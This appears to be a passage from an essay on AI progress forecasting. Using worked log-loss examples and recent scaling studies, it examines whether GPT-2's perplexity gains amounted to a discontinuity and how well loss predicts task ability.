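In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider debate on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but the same rate of growth transforms society in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

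Something similar can happen with log loss. Suppose a task has only one right answer, 20 words long, such as reciting a few lines of a poem. The chance that a model writes the whole answer correctly follows from its log loss:

chance of a perfect answer = e^(−20 × log loss per word)

If log loss on these answers falls by 0.10 every year, the chance rises like this:

| Year | Log loss per word | Perplexity | Chance of a perfect answer |
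|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 13.5% |

For three years the model almost never succeeds, and by the fifth it gets about one answer in seven right. AI Impacts' formula, with a window from year 1 to year 4, gives a discontinuity of zero for year 5 on log loss. On the chance of a perfect answer, treated as a linear trend, it gives:

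previous rate = (1.832 − 0.005) ÷ 3 = 0.609 points a year

year 5's advance = 13.534 − 1.832 = 11.702 points

discontinuity size = 11.702 ÷ 0.609 − 1 = 18.2 years

The same model is therefore exactly on trend by one measure and 18 years ahead by another. The discontinuity disappears if the success rate is treated as an exponential trend, because the rate has risen by the same factor every year. But someone deciding whether to use the model would care more about the rise from 2% to 14% than about the logarithm of the success rate.

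GPT-2's per-word gains compound over a sentence. On Penn Treebank, it lowered the record log loss by 0.259 per word, so it gave a typical 20-word sentence about 180 times as much probability as the previous record holder. The same factor is only 2.5 on WikiText-103 and nearly 4 million on WikiText-2. These factors don't measure how much better GPT-2 writes, because a good article can continue in many ways, and even GPT-2 would reproduce a given 20-word Penn Treebank sentence only about once in 10³¹ attempts.

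Perplexity is also an average, and some words matter much more to a reader than others. GPT-2's lead on WikiText-103 was 0.046 in log loss. A model could gain that much by making every word slightly more likely, too slightly for a reader to notice, or by making one word in a hundred about 100 times as likely and leaving the rest unchanged. If that word is the name of the person speaking, or the number of horns on a unicorn, the second kind of improvement would lead to much more coherent stories than the first. Nothing published shows that GPT-2's gain on WikiText-103 was concentrated in a few such words, but its large gain on LAMBADA, which scores only a hard final word, suggests it had improved at predicting words that depend on distant context.

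### How well loss predicts performance on tasks

Researchers now have much more evidence about this than Barnett and Branwen did. They usually train a set of models, measure each one's log loss on held-out text, and check whether the loss predicts its scores on other tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no trend.

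The text on which researchers measure loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the ranking reversed when it was measured on computer code. In another comparison, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in a second study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

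Despite the 39% figure, loss may still matter for the other tasks. One reading test seemed to show no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses. Still, forecasting a particular ability is difficult because it is hard to know beforehand which tasks will be predictable.

Average accuracy over several tasks tracks loss more closely than accuracy on a single task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Their average accuracy on five tasks, including LAMBADA, fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. On harder tasks, including math problems and programming, small models' accuracy was close to random, so the comparison used the probability each model gave the correct answer. Those results also fell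 on one curve.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar contrast for three models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was much noisier than loss, while the probability given to correct answers generally changed more smoothly. This fits the poem example, since a model can raise the probability of a correct answer for a long time before that answer becomes its first choice.

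Even when loss tracks ability, there are exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested five groups of models on reasoning problems after fine-tuning. In all five groups, a model with lower loss sometimes did better, but in three it also sometimes did worse. The difference came from weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. The value that gave the lowest loss didn't always give the best model after fine-tuning.

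Training after the main run, such as training to follow instructions, weakens the connection further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can change task scores substantially even when the computing power used for the main run stays the same. This matters less for GPT-2, which OpenAI tested without such training.

The newer studies support Barnett and Christiano on overall ability, which tends to improve steadily as loss falls, but are closer to Branwen and Yudkowsky on individual abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge, more than four years after Branwen imagined a forecaster failing at it.

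### Why GPT-2 is a hard case

The best evidence for a link between loss and ability applies only to models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that such models have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. GPT-2's four sizes were trained on the same text, so perplexity should be a good guide to which of them is most capable. But the evidence doesn't cover comparisons between GPT-2 and the previous record holders, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages and they were trained on the benchmarks' own text.

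On Penn Treebank, years of perplexity progress are a misleading measure of ability. The smallest GPT-2 fell well short of the previous record, so by this measure it was behind the field. But the record holder had learned only from the benchmark's stripped-down text and couldn't write a comma, so nobody would have chosen it to write a news article.

A fairer estimate of how surprising GPT-2's writing was would need earlier scores for long pieces of generated text. Zelikman looked for earlier examples to compare with GPT-2's and found that remarkably few papers had published any. He chose a story from a system that Facebook had built the year before. He thought it was impressive, but it was shorter and more repetitive than GPT-2's samples, and it was inconsistent about whether its scientists had discovered a virus, a chemical or a monster. One earlier example without a score is not enough to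 use AI Impacts' formula.
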